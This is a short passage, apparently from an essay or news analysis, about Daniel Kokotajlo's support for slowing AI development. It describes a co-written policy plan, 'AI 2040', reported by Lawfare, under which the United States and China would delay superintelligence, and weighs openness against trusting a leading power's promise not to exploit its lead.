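Kokotajlo now favours slowing down. According to Lawfare, "AI 2040", a policy plan he co-wrote, calls for the United States and China to delay superintelligence and be very open with each other about their AI research. That openness would remove much of the secrecy on which a decisive lead depends. The United States could instead keep its lead and promise not to exploit it, but China would have to trust that promise for as long as the lead lasted. If Chinese leaders expected to catch up within months, they would need to trust it only until then.
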